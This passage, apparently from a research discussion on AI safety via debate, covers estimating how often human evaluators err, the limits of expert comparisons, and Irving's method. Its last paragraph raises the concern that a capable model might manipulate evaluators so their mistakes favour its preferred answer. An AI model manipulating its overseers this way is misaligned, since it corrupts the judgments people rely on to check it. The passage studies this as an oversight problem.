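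Comparing ordinary people's answers with experts' answers is useful but only partly answers the objection. Suppose each question has a yes/no answer and the two groups disagree on 5% of them. If the experts are wrong on at most 1%, ordinary people are wrong on between 4% and 6%. If the experts' error rate is unknown, the disagreement puts no upper limit on ordinary people's error rate, because both groups may give the same wrong answer to many other questions. The company then has to measure the experts' errors instead.

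Irving's second method finds the largest φ at which debate is still useful, but people's actual error rate could be higher. For example, if debates stop working at φ = 0.03 and people are wrong on 10% of questions, the method will return a value below 0.03, and the result will not show that the error rate is higher.

Lago and colleagues can measure their β because it concerns reproducibility, which depends only on votes. Estimating φ requires knowing the facts. Many of the facts about the refund code eventually become known, when customers complain or accountants find a discrepancy, so a company can estimate how often its evaluators were wrong on past changes. For research on whether a future AI system is safe, the facts may become known too late to be useful.

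Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argues that modeling human error takes a much richer theory than a single number. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and on tasks they personally find hard. Many of those mistakes are fairly random, but mistakes caused by manipulation can all favor the answer the manipulator wants. An error rate measured on calm evaluators judging ordinary outputs may therefore be far too low when a capable model is trying to persuade the evaluators.
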